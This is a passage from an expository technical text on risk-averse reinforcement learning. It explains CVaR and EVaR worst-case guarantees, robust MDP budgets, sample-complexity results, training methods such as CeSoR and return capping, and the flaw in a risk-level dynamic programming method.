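Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply such a limit directly to the transitions. The true probability of each next state may differ from the recorded one by at most a factor of Λ in either direction:

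1/Λ ≤ δ ≤ Λ

The worst case is a weighted sum of the mean and a CVaR. To see why, set aside the share 1/Λ of the recorded distribution that the adversary can't remove, and write

δ = 1/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) · ζ

The lower limit on δ means that ζ is at least 0. Since δ has mean 1, so does ζ. The upper limit on δ means that ζ is at most (Λ − 1/Λ)/(1 − 1/Λ), which simplifies to Λ + 1. These are exactly the conditions for the CVaR envelope at level 1/(Λ + 1). The lowest average value of the next state is therefore

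(1/Λ) · mean + (1 − 1/Λ) · CVaR at level 1/(Λ + 1)

At Λ = 2, this is half the mean plus half the average over the worst third. In each step of the three-step game, the adversary can lower the chance of success from 1/2 to 1/4 but not to zero, so the average return over three steps is 0.75 instead of the 0 that a one-sided cap of 2 allows. Static CVaR at alpha = 1/2 also gives 0.75, but this is a coincidence. On the bridge, the lower limit makes no difference at Λ = 5, because the attack reduces the chance of a safe move only from 95% to 75%.

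The formula also addresses Osogami's objection to the plain cap. A small alpha lets the adversary ignore good outcomes, while a large alpha may keep it from putting enough weight on bad ones. Osogami's most general theorem replaces CVaR at each step with a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The two-sided limit is a special case, since the mean is CVaR at level 1.

Bennett and colleagues use the formula to estimate the worst average return of a policy from recorded transitions alone. They first estimate the quantile where the worst tail of next-state values ends, and then the CVaR. If some of the intermediate estimates are wrong, the range may be too wide, but it still contains the true value as the amount of data grows.

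The limit applies separately at each step, which amounts to assuming that the hidden factor is drawn independently each time. That could be true of the mood of the doctor on duty, but not of an unrecorded kidney disease, which affects every visit of the same patient. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which a persistent hidden factor changed a policy's value by an amount that grew exponentially with the number of steps.

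### Budgets that add up

A designer can also limit how often the adversary interferes. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets the adversary depart from the nominal model in only a fixed number of states, with a separate limit on the size of each departure. This reduces to the nominal problem when the budget is zero and to the rectangular problem when the budget equals the episode length.

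If each departure in the three-step game can double the chance of failure, one departure lowers the average return from 1.5 to 1, two lower it to 0.5 and three lower it to 0. A single departure keeps every episode's likelihood ratio at or below 2, so it lies inside the CVaR envelope at alpha = 1/2. In general, if the ratio for each departure is capped at c, k departures keep the episode's ratio at or below c to the power k.

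Chow and colleagues compare this budget with their own by taking logarithms, which turns their limit on a product into a limit on a sum:

log δ₁ + log δ₂ + … + log δ_T ≤ log η

During an episode, the count of departures never falls, but the sum of logarithms can, because a factor below 1 has a negative logarithm and so restores some of the adversary's budget.

EVaR has an additive budget too. Grand-Clément shows that limiting the KL divergence of whole episodes is the same as limiting the sum of the average divergences at each step. In the three-step game at alpha = 1/2, the limit is log 2, and the worst attack uses a third of it at each step. Because the limit applies to averages, a particular episode can exceed any corresponding cap, and the ratio of FFF under this attack is about 4.5.

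A budget that counts departures is easy to compute with, since the designer needs only one copy of the states for each possible number of past departures. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) studies this kind of budget and considers only agents that never randomise, because a self-driving car that reacts differently to identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict and for regulators to certify.

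But the agent's best response to a counted budget depends on how much of it the adversary has used. Grand-Clément notes that the agent must therefore observe the transition probabilities the adversary chose, as well as the resulting state. A robot can detect that it has slipped, but it can't tell from one slip whether the floor had become more slippery or it was unlucky. A policy that maximises static CVaR doesn't need this information, because it can base its decisions on the current state and the rewards collected so far.

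## How does the choice of alpha change the worst-case guarantee?

A smaller alpha raises the cap on the adversary's likelihood ratio, so the guarantee covers larger errors in the simulator. It also lowers the guaranteed return and increases the data needed to train the policy. The size of both effects depends on the task. Cutting alpha from 0.1 to 0.01 can lower the guaranteed return by anywhere from zero to several standard deviations.

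### What exactly does CVaR guarantee?

Take a fixed policy whose episodes follow the nominal model P. For every distribution Q whose likelihood ratio Q/P never exceeds 1/alpha,

E_Q(Z) ≥ CVaR of Z at level alpha

The bound is tight, because the worst-case attack lowers the average return to exactly CVaR.

At alpha = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean and the guarantee covers only the simulator itself. As alpha falls, every attack that was allowed before stays allowed, so CVaR can only fall or stay the same. If the lowest possible return has a positive probability, CVaR equals that return whenever alpha is at or below that probability, which is 1/8 in the three-step game and 0.143 on the bridge. If the lowest return has zero probability, CVaR only approaches it as alpha nears zero.

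The guarantee is a lower bound on the average return, so single episodes can fall below it. At alpha = 0.2 the bridge has a CVaR of 2.87 points, but every crossing earns either 0 or 10. To limit how often the return falls below some acceptable level, a designer can use the earlier inequality Q(A) ≤ P(A)/alpha, with A as the event that it does. Keeping such episodes to at most 5% under every attack allowed at alpha = 0.05 requires a policy that falls below that level in at most 0.25% of nominal episodes.

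### How much return does a given alpha cost?

The simplest case is a task with one kind of failure. If the failure has nominal probability p, the adversary can raise it to

min(1, p/alpha)

The worst-case guarantee therefore depends on the size of alpha relative to p. When alpha is above 0.143, crossing the bridge under attack earns 10 · (1 − 0.143/alpha) points. This equals the detour's 8 points at an alpha of about 0.71. A designer who allows the adversary to make falls even 1.5 times as likely should send the robot on the detour.

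Many returns are sums of small, nearly independent rewards and roughly follow a normal distribution. The mean of a normal distribution below its alpha-quantile has a known formula:

CVaR = μ − σ · φ(z)/alpha

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the return, z is the alpha-quantile of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. For EVaR, which limits KL divergence to log(1/alpha), the worst attack shifts the whole normal distribution down without changing its width. A shift of k standard deviations has a KL divergence of k²/2, so the adversary can shift the distribution by at most k = √(2 · log(1/alpha)) standard deviations.

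A designer who knows only the standard deviation can still bound the loss. For any ratio ξ in the envelope, the attack lowers the average return by

μ − E[ξZ] = E[(1 − ξ)(Z − μ)]

because 1 − ξ has mean zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of ξ times σ. The variance of ξ is its chi-squared divergence, which is at most 1/alpha − 1 for a capped ratio, as shown earlier. The loss is therefore at most

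√((1 − alpha)/alpha) · σ

A task with a single kind of failure reaches this limit when the failure has a probability of exactly alpha.

| alpha | Cap on the ratio | A 1% failure becomes | Loss for a normal return, CVaR | Loss for a normal return, EVaR | Largest loss for any return, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 0.80 σ | 1.18 σ | 1.00 σ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 1.75 σ | 2.15 σ | 3.00 σ |
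| 0.05 | 20 | 20% | 2.06 σ | 2.45 σ | 4.36 σ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100% | 2.67 σ | 3.03 σ | 9.95 σ |

Lowering alpha from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the cap on the adversary's likelihood ratio tenfold. This lowers the worst-case expected return by less than one standard deviation if returns are normally distributed, but it can lower it by seven standard deviations if there is a rare disaster.

EVaR has no such limit in terms of standard deviations. If the return varies only because of the one-in-a-million motor fault, which lowers it by 10,000 points, its standard deviation is 10 points. At alpha = 0.05, the KL adversary lowers the average return by about 2,600 points, or 260 standard deviations.

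The bound in the last column also limits how much average return a designer gives up by choosing the policy with the highest CVaR over the one with the highest mean. The cautious policy's mean is at least its own CVaR, which is at least the CVaR of the high-mean policy. That CVaR is at most √((1 − alpha)/alpha) · σ below the high-mean policy's mean, so the cautious policy's mean is also at most that far below it. At alpha = 0.2 the factor is 2 and the bridge has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the detour's mean can be at most 7 points below the bridge's, and it is actually 0.57 points below.

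### Choosing alpha from the size of the model error

A designer may be able to say how accurate the simulator is at each step and want to know which alpha covers that error. Suppose that the real probability of any transition is at most 1 + e times its simulated value. Over T steps the errors multiply, so an episode can be up to (1 + e)^T times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The guarantee covers every such error if

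alpha ≤ 1/(1 + e)^T

An error of 1% per step compounds to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, so alpha must be at most about 0.37. An error of 10% per step over the same 100 steps gives a factor of nearly 14,000, so alpha must be at most about 0.00007. At 1% per step over 1,000 steps, alpha must be at most about 0.00005. An alpha of 0.05 covers errors of 3% per step over 100 steps, but only 0.3% per step over 1,000.

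Few simulators are this accurate. The condition applies to every transition, including rare ones, whose probabilities are hard to measure. For a transition with a probability of 1%, it takes about 10,000 observations to reduce the standard error of the estimate to a tenth of that probability.

The conversion is also very cautious, because it allows for an episode in which every step has the largest possible ratio. Such an episode is unusual. If the three-step game is extended to 100 steps, and each step fails with probability 0.5 in the simulator and 0.55 in reality, the average number of successes falls from 50 in the simulator to 45 in reality. Only an episode with 100 failures has a ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 13,800), and fewer than 1% of real episodes have a ratio above 20.

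The designer can then apply the earlier correction for a small share of episodes above the cap. At alpha = 0.05, CVaR is 39.7 successes, and the guaranteed average is still about 39.5 assuming the 0.6% of real episodes above the cap have no successes. At alpha = 0.00007, no correction is necessary, but the guaranteed average drops to about 30. Requiring the cap to hold for every episode therefore lowers the guaranteed average by nine or ten successes to cover very rare episodes.

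A cap on each step suits this kind of error better, as it did with the gusts of wind earlier. If the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1.1, which is iterated CVaR at alpha = 0.91, it can raise the chance of failure to at most 0.55. The guaranteed average is then 45, which is the real value. For long episodes, static CVaR is the better choice when the errors are concentrated in a few steps.

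### When only an approximate model is available

So far CVaR itself has been exact, computed from the true nominal model. In practice, a designer may want the CVaR of the real return but have only an approximate model from which to compute it. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, bound the error without using likelihood ratios. They assume that for every value z, the probability of a return of at most z differs by no more than ε between the model and reality. Converted from their costs to returns, the result for alpha above ε is

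true CVaR at alpha ≥ (1 − ε/alpha) · (model's CVaR at alpha − ε) + (ε/alpha) · (lowest possible return)

The proof moves probability ε from the best returns to the lowest possible return, as in the total-variation attack described earlier. The worst alpha fraction then consists of this moved probability and the worst alpha − ε of the model's own returns.

In the bridge example, if each move succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator and 90% of the time in reality, the chance of a fall differs by 0.128 between the two. At alpha = 0.5, the simulator's CVaR is 7.15 points. The formula takes the simulator's CVaR at level 0.372 (0.5 − 0.128), which is 6.16, and averages it with the lowest return, 0, which gets a weight of about 0.26. The result is 4.58, which equals the true CVaR.

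If alpha is at most ε, the bound is the lowest possible return. With this simulator, that happens for every alpha up to 0.128. A small alpha therefore protects the average return against larger errors in P, but it also makes the computed CVaR depend more on the part of the model that is hardest to get right.

Pariente and Indelman apply the same result to a finite sample by treating the recorded returns as the approximate model. With n independent episodes, ε is √(log 20 / (2n)) at 95% confidence. Getting ε below alpha takes about 600 episodes at alpha = 0.05 and about 15,000 at alpha = 0.01. With fewer episodes, the bound is no better than the lowest possible return.

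Their later paper, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), uses such bounds to save computing time when an agent sees only partial or noisy evidence of the state, which makes planning slow. The planner replaces the full model with a simpler one, for example one with a sensor model that is faster to compute, and calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's CVaR under the full model. It then uses these bounds to rule out inferior actions. In the paper's tests, the method was substantially faster with little loss in performance.

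### How much data does a small alpha require?

Theorists often measure the cost of learning by regret. After each episode, they record how far the CVaR of the current policy lies below the best achievable CVaR, and they add up these gaps over K episodes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that for static CVaR, with S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret that grows more slowly than

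√(S · A · K / alpha)

The average gap per episode is then about √(SA/(alpha · K)). An agent needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/alpha to reach a given accuracy, so alpha = 0.05 takes 20 times as many episodes as the ordinary mean (alpha = 1).

Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for returns with a sufficiently smooth distribution. For other returns they proved only the worse rate of √(SAK)/alpha. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, showed that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for all distributions, including returns that take only a few values, as in *Frozen Lake*.

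The proof uses the threshold formula, z − (average shortfall)/alpha. At z = 0 no episode falls short, so the formula gives 0. The best threshold must do at least as well, so its average shortfall is at most alpha. Because the shortfall is between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, and its standard deviation is at most √alpha. Dividing by alpha gives noise of at most 1/√alpha. The earlier analysis used a variance bound of 1, which gives 1/alpha. The full proof also accounts for errors in the learned model.

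These errors add terms to the regret that still grow as 1/alpha. Chen notes that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the better term dominates only once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/alpha² and S³AH²/alpha, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For a grid of 16 squares with four actions, 100 steps and alpha = 0.05, the first threshold is about 10¹⁴ episodes. The result establishes how regret grows in the long run, but for any realistic amount of training the proven bound still depends on 1/alpha.

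For iterated CVaR the dependence is steeper. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study a learner that can ask a simulator for the next state from any state and action. With discount factor γ and accuracy ε, their method needs at most about

S · A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · alpha² · ε²)

samples. Their lower bound grew only as 1/alpha, which left open whether a better method could avoid the square. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, proved a lower bound that grows as 1/alpha², so the square is unavoidable. Halving alpha roughly quadruples the number of samples. The bound of Mortensen and Talebi has a weaker dependence on the discount factor than the upper bound does, so the best rate for long horizons remains unknown.

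A learner that can't choose which state to start from may need far more samples. Deng and colleagues' comparison includes an earlier lower bound for learning iterated CVaR in ordinary episodes, which grows as (1/alpha)^(H − 1). At alpha = 0.05 and ten steps, this is 20⁹, or about 500 billion. The bound is so large because the adversary's budget renews at every step. An adversary that can make an unlikely transition 20 times as likely at each step can regularly reach states that almost never occur under the nominal model, and the learner has to know what happens there. Static CVaR avoids this because the cap of 20 applies to the whole episode.

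### Why can't a learner go all the way to the worst case?

Both of these rates become infinite as alpha approaches zero, and Mortensen and Talebi prove that no method can avoid this. They consider a state from which one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The worst case is the good state if p is exactly 1, but the bad state if p is even slightly lower, such as 0.999999. The learner can't tell these two simulators apart until it sees a transition to the bad state, and the expected wait for one grows without bound as p approaches 1. So no fixed number of samples is enough for every such simulator. The same argument applies to static risk measures.

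Learning becomes possible again if every transition that can occur has at least some minimum probability. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is then about S · A divided by this minimum. For the one-in-a-million motor fault, this means about a million samples for each state-action pair.

An alpha above zero avoids the problem by limiting how much an unseen event can lower CVaR. If returns lie between 0 and 100, adding a disaster of probability p to the simulator lowers CVaR by at most 100 · p/alpha, which is 0.002 points when alpha = 0.05 and p is one in a million. Alpha therefore also determines how rare an event must be before the designer can leave it out of the simulator with little effect on CVaR.

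### Training on the worst episodes

Large tasks have too many states to estimate each one separately, so designers usually train a neural network by policy gradient. The program simulates a batch of episodes and adjusts the network to make actions from better episodes more likely. The standard version for CVaR keeps only the worst alpha fraction of the batch and weights each episode by how far its return falls below VaR.

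*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with this method. First, it wastes most of its data. From a batch of 400 episodes, it uses 20 at alpha = 0.05 and four at alpha = 0.01. Second, training can stop. If more than an alpha fraction of episodes share the lowest return, VaR equals that return, so every weight is zero and the network doesn't change.

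The second problem follows from the formula min(1, p/alpha). When the chance of failure is above alpha, the adversary can make failure certain, so a small reduction in that chance doesn't improve CVaR. On *Frozen Lake* at alpha = 0.05, a policy that fails 60% of the time scores the same as one that fails 90% of the time. The score begins to rise only when failures drop below 5%, and an untrained policy fails far more often than that.

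More training rarely helps. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within n updates, each using a batch of N episodes, is at most n · exp(−2N(β − alpha)²). With alpha = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" calls this effect "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee that averages 32 points. At alpha = 0.05, the longer path is better. During standard training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the network never learned from them. In most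 updates, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered around until it had lost 32 points.

### Remedies for wasted episodes

Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes in their method, CeSoR. Training begins at alpha = 1, where every episode counts, and lowers alpha to its target over the first 80% of updates. Meanwhile, a second program learns which conditions lead to low returns and simulates them more often. In the maze, it can make the guard appear more often and charge higher fees. Its target distribution is the worst-case attack from the risk envelope. The method then reweights the episodes to correct for the altered conditions. If the second program matched its target exactly, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most alpha times its former value, which would make up for the episodes ignored when alpha is below 1.

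In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with CeSoR, which combines harder conditions with a gradual change in alpha. It continued to overlook that path when given only the harder conditions, and when only alpha changed gradually, it learned the short path first and kept to it.

Their driving test used alpha = 0.01 and had a car follow an erratic driver who brakes hard in 0.2% of decisions. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than a policy trained only for average return. In a third test, where the agent rents servers to handle user requests, the standard method always kept eight servers running. CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose, so it did better in the worst episodes and lost less average return. Poor training may therefore cause some of the loss in average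 return that designers blame on a small alpha.

The method needs at least partial control over the simulation's conditions. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement. It keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap C as C, so the agent maximises the average of min(Z, C). The idea follows from the threshold formula, because z minus the shortfall of Z below z equals min(Z, z). For a fixed threshold, the policy with the best capped average therefore also has the best value in the formula. Mead and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy.

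One test is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, but the agent ends with 1,024 tokens in only 26% of games and with nothing in the rest. Under a cap of 30 tokens, for example, ending with 1,024 tokens counts no more than ending with 30, so the agent has little reason to risk everything. It can still learn from games that go well, which the standard method discards.

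Nobody knows the correct cap before training, so return capping gradually moves the cap towards the VaR of the current policy. It never lets the cap fall below a minimum, which the designer sets slightly above the return of an overly cautious policy, such as never betting. Return capping consistently beat the standard methods in the tests. But if the minimum were above the correct cap, the agent would be rewarded for returns that CVaR ignores.

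CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to alpha. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a gradient for this average to the standard CVaR gradient, because a program can learn VaR step by step from all episodes. Luo and Delage compared the methods on batches of 20 episodes, so the standard method had only two useful episodes at alpha = 0.1 and four at alpha = 0.2.

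In a version of the maze at alpha = 0.1, the standard method failed to learn. Return capping earned high returns but didn't settle on the safe path in every training run, even with the correct cap. The new method quickly settled on the safe path. In a landing task at alpha = 0.2, landing on the right half of the ground added a large random reward or penalty with a mean of zero. Only the new method landed on the left nearly every time. Luo and Delage haven't proved that the VaR part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting point, but the designer can phase it out during training and continue with the standard gradient.

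Their experiments leave out CeSoR because it requires control over the environment's randomness, and they don't test any alpha below 0.1. At alpha = 0.01, a batch of 20 episodes has less than a one-in-five chance of including any episode from the worst 1%. For an alpha that small, the driving experiment by Greenberg and colleagues is still better evidence, but it depended on a simulator that could produce emergency stops on demand.

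## Can the cautious policy be computed step by step?

Policy-gradient training can get stuck, and even when it works, it doesn't prove that no better policy exists. Dynamic programming can find a provably optimal policy for the average return by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This doesn't work directly for static CVaR, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. A 2015 method by Chow and colleagues seemed to solve the problem by adding one number to the state, but in 2023 Hau and colleagues proved that it can return the wrong policy, with a value that makes the policy look safer than it is. An older method, which tracks the reward collected so far, is correct but can need much larger tables.

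### Why the present state is not enough

Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 points, each with probability 1/2. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where it can choose between 4 points for certain and a gamble that yields 0 or 12 points with equal probability. At alpha = 3/4, its four possible plans compare as follows.

| After 0 points | After 10 points | Returns, with probability 1/4 each | CVaR |
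|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 4 for certain | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 7.33 |
| gamble | gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 | 7.33 |
| 4 for certain | gamble | 4, 4, 10, 22 | 6.00 |
| gamble | 4 for certain | 0, 12, 14, 14 | 8.67 |

The best plan gambles after scoring 0 points and plays safe after scoring 10. After 10 points, winning the gamble would bring the return to 22, which is in the best quarter of outcomes and so adds nothing to CVaR, while losing would still lower CVaR. After 0 points, winning brings the return to only 12, which does count toward CVaR. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both cases alike, so its CVaR can't exceed 7.33, even if it chooses at random.

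A designer could plan separately for every history, but 20 steps with two outcomes each already produce about a million histories. The practical methods therefore compress the history into a single number.

### Adding the risk level to the state

Chow and colleagues use the risk level, y, which starts at alpha and is the reciprocal of the adversary's remaining budget. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state s′ by ξ(s′), the level there becomes y · ξ(s′). With P(s′) for the nominal probability of s′ after the chosen action, r for the reward and γ for the discount factor, their equation in terms of returns is

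V(s, y) = max over actions of min over ξ of Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · [ r + γ · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) ]

The sum runs over all next states. The factors ξ(s′) must lie between 0 and 1/y and average 1 under P. In iterated CVaR, the level instead resets to alpha at every step.

The equation gives the right answer for the game above. The adversary does best by raising the probability of the bad start from 1/2 to 2/3. After 0 points, the level is then 3/4 · 4/3 = 1, where CVaR is the plain mean, so the agent prefers the gamble, worth 6, to the certain 4. After 10 points, the level is 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2, where the gamble is worth 0, so the agent takes the certain 4. The value is 2/3 · 6 + 1/3 · 14 = 8.67.

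The method was attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the rewards, so a modest number of grid points can cover it. The table also contains every level, so it seemed to supply the best policy for every starting alpha at once. Chow and colleagues stated as theorems that the equation's solution equals the best achievable CVaR, that acting on it gives an optimal policy, and that the error from using a finite grid vanishes as the grid gets finer.

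The test used a map with 3,312 positions and 80 obstacles, with 21 levels for each position, and the computation took about two hours. Each move added 1 point to the penalty, a collision added 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. After training, each obstacle was shifted to a neighbouring cell with probability 1/2, and the policies were run 400 times. The policy trained for the average crashed more than 120 times, and the one trained at alpha = 0.11 crashed five times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's penalty was 18.9 points, compared with 18.1 for the other policy. These results were measured, so they don't depend on the optimality theorems. The CVaR guarantee doesn't cover them either, because a collision in a cell that was empty in the simulator had zero probability there, and reweighting can't change that.

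### The order of policy and adversary

The equation rests on a decomposition by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that is correct for a fixed policy. If the next state is s with nominal probability p(s), and the adversary changes this to q(s), then

CVaR at alpha = min over q of Σ q(s) · (CVaR of the return from s, at level alpha · q(s)/p(s))

where no q(s) may exceed p(s)/alpha. Hau and colleagues give a short proof. Group the episodes by their next state, and fix the total probability that the adversary gives each group. The remaining choices in one group don't restrict those in another, so the adversary can minimise each group separately, and each of these minimisations is a CVaR problem with its own level.

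The formula gives the correct value for the three-step game. At alpha = 1/2, the adversary makes the first step fail with probability 3/4. After a failure, the level is 3/4 and the two remaining steps have a CVaR of 2/3. After a success, the level is 1/4, the remaining steps have a CVaR of 0, and the agent keeps its 1 point. The total is 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.75, as before.

The error arises when the designer also chooses the policy. In the correct problem, the designer commits to a policy and the adversary responds. The equation of Chow and colleagues puts the best action at the next state inside the adversary's minimum, so the agent responds to the attack instead. Moving second can help the agent and never hurts it, so the computed value can be too high. The last step of their induction proof moves the choice of policy back outside the adversary's choice, which is valid only if both orders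 give the same value, a condition game theorists call a saddle point.

The counterexample of Hau and colleagues has only one decision. A game starts in state A or state B with probability 1/2 each. In B the agent receives 10 points. In A it can pass and receive 0 points, or gamble, which loses 50 points with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. Alpha is 0.5, so the adversary can give A any probability from 0 to 1, and the CVaR level in A happens to equal that probability.

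| Adversary's probability of A | Worst average if the agent gambles | Average if the agent passes | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the agent always gambles, the adversary chooses 0.4 and makes the gamble a certain loss, so the average is −14. If the agent always passes, the adversary chooses 1 and the average is 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. The dynamic program instead takes the minimum of the last column, where the agent passes if A is unlikely and gambles if A is likely. It returns 4, a CVaR that no policy achieves.

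A real agent can't make this switch, because in A it can't observe what probability the adversary gave to A. It has only the level that the program calculated in advance. At the program's solution this level is 0.6, where passing and gambling look equally good, so the true CVaR of the resulting policy is 0 or −14, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

A finer grid doesn't help. The calculation converges, but its limit can differ from the best CVaR.

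### Wrong policies and later algorithms

In a second example by Hau and colleagues, the method picks a clearly inferior action. The game again starts in A or B with equal probability, and alpha is 0.5. In B the agent receives 200 points. In A it can pass, take an even bet on losing 100 or winning 400, or take a riskier gamble. The even bet is best, with a CVaR of 50, but the method computes a value of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0. It doesn't select the even bet at any alpha, even though the even bet is the only optimal action when alpha is between 0.375 and 0.6875. Raising the stakes of the riskier gamble can make the loss from the wrong choice arbitrarily large, and with other numbers the same failure can occur at any alpha strictly between 0 and 1.

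The error had spread by then. According to Hau and colleagues, it undermines the optimality claim of a faster version by Stanko and Macek (2019). Chapman and co-authors (2019) and Ding and Feinberg (2022) used the 2015 result unchanged, as did Jin and co-authors (2019) to plan the motion of automated cars among human drivers. A 2021 method extended the result, without proof, to agents that are still learning which model is true. Chapman's group had hinted at the problem, but most researchers accepted that the method was optimal. Hau and colleagues suspect that most researchers missed the error because the decomposition does work for evaluating a policy.

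For EVaR, a similar decomposition by Ni and Lai (2022) fails even when evaluating a fixed policy. In the counterexample, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and alpha is 0.75. The true EVaR is about 0.14, but the decomposition gives 0.33, which is the CVaR, because it limits each state's probability to 1/alpha times its nominal value. The KL adversary doesn't face this limit. Hau and colleagues repaired the formula by letting the adversary divide an additive KL budget among the states, but the repaired version is still unsafe for choosing a policy.

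VaR doesn't have this problem. Its decomposition has a maximum over risk levels where CVaR's has a minimum, and swapping the order of two maximisations doesn't change the result. So the stepwise method with risk levels works for VaR, which has no risk envelope, but fails for CVaR because its envelope introduces an adversary.

### Why the computed value can only be too high

To find the cause, Godbout and Durand asked when the method evaluates its own policy correctly. They define the evaluation gap as the computed value minus the policy's true CVaR and prove that it is never negative. The computed value is the actual policy's average return under one permitted attack, the one the program found. CVaR is the average return under the most damaging permitted attack, so it can't exceed the computed value.

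The gap is zero exactly when at least one worst-case attack on whole episodes can be written as a sequence of levels that meets three conditions:

- The level starts at alpha and ends at alpha times the episode's likelihood ratio.
- At each step, the average of the next levels under the nominal probabilities equals the current level.
- At every point in the episode, the action taken is the one that the policy prescribes for that level.

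In the even-bet example, the method's policy passes in A when the level is at most 0.5 and takes the riskier gamble when it is higher. The program finds an attack that leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. The level in A is then 0.5, so the agent passes, and the average return is 100 (the mean of 0 and 200). The actual agent therefore always passes in A, and the worst attack on it makes A certain, for a return of 0. The program never evaluates a pass with A certain, because making A certain raises the level there to 1, where the policy gambles. The evaluation gap is 100 points.

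The third condition doesn't restrict policies that ignore the level, so they never have a gap. Some policies that use the level don't have one either. In the same game, Godbout and Durand construct a policy that takes the even bet at levels of 0.5 and above and passes below that. Its computed value and its true CVaR are both 50, the best achievable. The search still rejects it, because it compares this accurate 50 with the inflated 100. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the errors are now in the evaluation method instead of the simulator.

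Nobody knows whether every policy can be rewritten, for a given alpha, in a form that has no gap. There is also no known general way to detect a gap without first computing the policy's true CVaR by other means.

### No single policy for every alpha

One table also can't serve every alpha, and a better algorithm for the same table wouldn't change that. Godbout and Durand prove this with the even-bet game. For three starting levels, they work out which action is best in A and what level the worst attack on that action produces there.

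| Starting alpha | Best action in A | Factor on the probability of A | Level in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | pass | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | even bet | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | riskier gamble | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The agent arrives in A at level 0.5 in all three cases, but each case requires a different action, so a rule that depends only on the state and the level can't be right for all of them. The level records how much of the adversary's budget is left, but the best action in A also depends on the returns the agent could have had in B. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each alpha of interest. They still think the approach is worth repairing, because levels between 0 and 1 are much easier to discretize than rewards.

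### Tracking the reward instead

The older method, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott described in 2011, adds the reward collected so far to the state. It uses the threshold formula for CVaR, z − (average shortfall below z)/alpha. For a fixed threshold z, ordinary dynamic programming can minimize the average shortfall once the state includes the running total. The designer then picks the best z. The formula involves only maximizing over policies and thresholds, with no adversary, so the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues confirm that their refutation doesn't apply to methods of this kind.

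In the game at the start of this section, suppose z is 14. After 0 points, the certain 4 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the gamble leaves 14 or 2, an average of 8, so the agent gambles. After 10 points, the certain 4 leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average of 2, so the agent takes the certain 4. The overall average shortfall is 4, and 14 − 4/0.75 = 8.67, which is the correct optimum.

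The drawback is the size of the table. A risk level is always between 0 and 1, but a running total can take any value that the rewards allow. The three-step game has only four possible totals, and its 100-step version has 101. With discounting, a success at step 5 is worth less than one at step 4, so almost every history can have its own total, and 20 steps may again produce about a million. Rounding the totals keeps the table small but introduces errors, and how coarsely to round depends on the task. Chow and colleagues, among others, considered the method impractical for this reason.

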